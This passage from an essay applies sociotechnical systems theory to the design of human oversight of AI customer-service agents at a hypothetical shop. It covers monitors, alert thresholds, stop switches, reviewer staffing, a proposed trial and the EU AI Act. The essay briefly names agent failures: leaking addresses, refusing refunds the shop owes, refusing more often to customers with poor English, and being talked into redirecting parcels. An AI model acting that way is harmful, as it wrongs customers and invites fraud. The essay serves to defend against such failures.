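- Keep revising. Cherns called this principle "incompletion", because new demands keep making old designs unsuitable.

The evidence for these principles is weaker than their long use suggests. *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) repeats a warning from earlier reviews that researchers in this field published their successes but rarely their failures. With so few published failures for comparison, nobody could tell which parts of a design had helped.

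### Listing harms and deadlines

Suppose an online shop uses AI agents to handle 40,000 customer conversations a day. The agents can look up orders, change delivery addresses and grant refunds. Eight reviewers, most of whom used to answer customers, oversee the agents from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The reviewers begin by listing possible harms and how quickly someone must stop each one.

| Harm | Deadline for stopping it | Who or what can stop it |
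|---|---|---|
| An agent shows a customer a stranger's address | Before the message goes out | Software |
| A thief persuades an agent to redirect a parcel | Before parcels leave at 6 a.m. | A reviewer |
| An agent refuses a refund that the shop owes | A few days | A reviewer |
| Agents refuse more refunds to customers who write poor English | Weeks, because the pattern appears only across many cases | An analyst and the engineers |

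The parcels leave two hours before the reviewers start work. If engineers program the warehouse to hold any parcel with a suspicious new address, nobody has to work at night. If managers staff a night shift anyway, perhaps to serve overseas customers, engineers can leave out the hold, and fewer honest customers will wait an extra day.

A team that worries mostly about one harm may leave others off the list. Davis, Challenger and colleagues (2014), in *Advancing socio-technical systems thinking*, analysed the 1989 crowd disaster at the Hillsborough football stadium in England. The police and other authorities had concentrated on hooliganism, so they put security ahead of safety, and failing radios and poor coordination made matters worse. A shop that has lost money to refund fraud might similarly overlook customers its agents wrongly turn away.

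### Deciding which cases software settles

McKay and colleagues describe three ways to divide work between people and machines. Designers can automate everything possible and leave people the rest, which creates the kind of job Bainbridge warned about. They can also assign each task permanently to whichever does it better, or let tasks move between the two as conditions change.

The shop gives software the job of protecting addresses, because no reviewer could read 40,000 conversations before the messages go out. A program compares each message with the customer's account and blocks it if it contains an address that isn't in the account. The program will also block some harmless messages, such as one about a gift for a friend. This creates a new task for people, who have to release those messages while the customer waits.

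Managers' choices also affect the software. If they write a precise refund policy, a program can settle most refunds by checking them against it, but if the policy is vague, even a good model has to guess, as the permission checkers did when users hadn't stated an agent's limits.

### Setting the threshold and the rota

The monitor gives every conversation a risk score. A threshold that flags 1% of them produces 400 alerts a day. If each of the eight reviewers has 300 minutes a day for alerts, they can spend six minutes on each alert. Engineers and managers choose the threshold together, after using seeded cases to measure how much accuracy reviewers lose when they have less time.

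Suppose reviewers spend two of the six minutes searching for the customer's earlier orders. If engineers display those orders beside the conversation, managers can have six reviewers do the work of eight, or have all eight review 600 alerts instead of 400.

The rota also affects the threshold. In December the number of conversations doubles and two reviewers go on leave. If the threshold stayed the same, each alert would get only two and a quarter minutes, so the engineers need to see the holiday rota before they choose December's threshold.

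### Assigning the authority to stop

If the only switch turns off every agent at once, managers will probably reserve it for a director, who may be hard to reach. If engineers build a separate switch for refunds, managers can let any reviewer use it, because a mistaken stop only delays some payments. If managers decide that reviewers may stop refunds without asking, engineers have to make sure the agents can resume without losing anyone's case.

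The reviewers shouldn't report to a manager whose bonus depends on how many conversations the agents finish without help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this kind of separation to avoid a conflict of interest.

Deciding who should see each reviewer's results on seeded cases is harder. The same paper warns that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Following Cherns, the shop could show each reviewer only their own results and give managers the team's average. It would then have to pay any bonus to the whole team, which would give each person less reason to check carefully.

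### Keeping skills and fixing causes

Cherns thought that groups need more skills than their daily work requires, so that they can adapt. At the shop, each reviewer practices answering customers without AI for half a day a week. This takes a tenth of their review time and leaves 5.4 minutes for each alert. For these sessions, engineers have to send customers to the reviewers and switch off the suggested replies. If software later settles all refunds, reviewers will stop seeing them in the queue, and managers will have to add refund cases to the practice sessions.

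The last step is to make sure that reviewers' findings lead to changes in the agents. Suppose reviewers notice that agents keep refusing refunds on gifts because the buyer and the recipient have different names. Correcting each refusal wouldn't stop new ones, so a reviewer, an engineer and the manager responsible for refunds meet weekly to choose which repeated errors to fix. The group can try ideas freely if engineers can test and reverse a change within an hour, but has to choose more carefully if testing takes a month. Engineers also add to the team's tools by turning each fixed error into a test that the next version of the agents must pass.

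### Writing the design down

The documentation template from Gaube and colleagues can hold the finished design. It has 28 entries, which cover the task layer and then the parts and the monitoring loop of each of the three oversight layers. Four of the shop's might look like this, with a last column that isn't in the template:

| Part of real-time oversight | Entry | What to reconsider if it changes |
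|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop parcel theft without delaying honest customers | Alert threshold |
| Technology | Risk scores and a parcel hold, which fail if order data arrive late | Night staffing |
| Personnel | Eight reviewers, any of whom may stop refunds | Design of the refund switch |
| Organization | Review from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., half a day a week of unaided work | Threshold, parcel hold and customer routing |

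The template asks about limited resources and technological dependencies, and Gaube and colleagues report that filling it in revealed dependencies that people might have overlooked. They also found that good answers required technical experts, specialists in governance and ethics, and people who work with the system. But engineers could still complete the technology entry, and managers the organization entry, without talking to each other, which the extra column makes harder.

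### A trial of joint optimization

The shop's plan is reasonable, but nobody knows whether designing tools and work organization together would prevent more harm than designing them separately. A trial could test this by comparing all four combinations of old or new tools with old or new work organization. One shop with eight reviewers is too small for this, so suppose several companies contribute 24 such teams.

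The old tools list alerts in order of arrival and show the monitor's reasons immediately. The new tools rank the alerts and hide the reasons until the reviewer has judged the alert. Under the old work organization, reviewers must close every alert and need a supervisor's permission to stop refunds. Under the new one, they may leave low-ranked alerts unread, can stop refunds themselves, and learn what happened to their findings.

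The researchers should write down a prediction before they start. The theory suggests that the new tools may do harm under the old work organization, because judging first takes longer and reviewers who must close every alert will rush. Reviewers will have time to use the tools well if they can leave some alerts unread.

People in one team can't easily work under different rules, so the researchers randomly assign 12 teams to each work organization. Every team then uses the old tools for three months and the new tools for three months, in random order. The researchers measure five outcomes:

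- detection, the share of seeded harmful cases that reviewers stop
- false alarms, the share of harmless conversations that they interrupt
- delay, the time between a harmful action and the stop
- cost, including wages, computing and engineers' time
- staff turnover, the share of reviewers who leave

Turnover is the weakest of these measures. If 30% of reviewers leave in a normal year, only about 29 of the 192 would leave in six months. Every team also uses both sets of tools, so the trial can compare turnover only between the two ways of organizing work.

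Some invented results for detection show what the researchers should look for:

| Seeded cases stopped | Old work | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 60% | 65% |
| New tools | 65% | 80% |

The new tools add 5 percentage points under the old work organization and 15 under the new one, so their average effect is 10 points. Tools that worked equally well under both could have the same average effect. The interaction is the difference between 15 and 5, which is also 10 points. It is the result of interest because it measures complementarity, which is how much the benefit of the tools depends on how the work is organized.

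This interaction alone wouldn't prove the strong claim. The claim needs the predicted reversal, where the new tools reduce detection under the old work organization and raise it under the new one. The researchers should therefore also report the tools' effect under each work organization separately.

The trial needs a larger sample to detect the interaction than the average effect of either change. The average effect is the mean of two differences, whereas the interaction is one difference minus the other, so its margin of error is twice as wide. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many cases. With the usual statistical thresholds, the researchers would need about 670 seeded cases in total to detect an average effect of 10 points, about 2,700 to detect an interaction of 10 points, and nearly 11,000 to detect an interaction of 5 points.

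One seeded case per team per working day would provide about 2,900 cases in six months. These calculations treat the cases as independent, but reviewers differ in skill, so the trial may need more cases. If each team uses both sets of tools, a team that is unusually good throughout won't distort the estimate of the interaction, but reviewers may carry habits from one set to the other. Given the field's record, the researchers should also commit in advance to publishing the result, whatever it is.

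### What the EU AI Act asks of each side

A company that buys its AI system controls only part of the design. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. The shop's agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness usually would.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system. The provider builds some of the measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically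 do all this at each decision.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend its use and tell the provider if they find a serious risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace. The article otherwise leaves deployers free to organize their own staff.

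The provider therefore designs the scores, the screen and the stop button, often without knowing how many people will use them. The deployer chooses the staffing and training after most of the technical design is finished. The duty to identify measures for the deployer encourages providers to think about the overseers' work, and reports from deployers can improve later versions. But neither article requires the two companies to choose a threshold together. A provider could make joint design easier by letting deployers adjust the threshold and telling them how many alerts to expect at each setting.

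The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Speed, cost and divided control

AI models may change every few months, while a company can take a year to agree on new job descriptions. The shop can reduce this problem by defining jobs in terms of harms and authority, which change slowly. For example, a reviewer must still stop parcel theft after the model changes. Engineers can adjust thresholds and instructions for each model. Before switching models, the team can repeat its seeded cases and postpone the switch if detection falls. Reviewers will still learn late about new kinds of mistakes that the seeded cases don't cover.

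The procedure also takes people away from other work, so a company should save it for serious harms that depend on human judgement. The program that blocks strangers' addresses needs little joint design, apart from assigning someone to release harmless messages. McKay and colleagues suggest comparing designs in a computer simulation of staff and customers before paying for a real change. They describe such a test for their restaurant but didn't run it, and its results would depend on what the designers assumed about people's behaviour.

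Participation is also slow. Cherns thought people should have the chance to help design their own jobs, according to STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*. But Mumford reports that in Norway workers expected any change from management to be for the worse, and engineers feared for their status. Danish experience suggested change was extremely difficult while a company was laying people off. That could be a serious problem for the shop if the agents have replaced the reviewers' former colleagues. The shop could first guarantee the reviewers' jobs, because a reviewer who knows how to save two minutes per alert has little reason to mention it if two people will then lose their jobs. It could then start with two reviewers and an engineer for a few weeks instead of consulting everyone.

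In many companies, an engineering manager runs the monitor and an operations manager employs the reviewers, so no single manager can choose both the tools and the work. A company can make one person responsible for the harms that the monitor and reviewers miss, with a budget for both software and staff. Otherwise, it can require both managers to approve any change to the monitor's threshold or the number of reviewers. A company that buys its monitor can ask for a contract that includes adjustable thresholds and full access to the logs, though a small company may have little influence over a large supplier.
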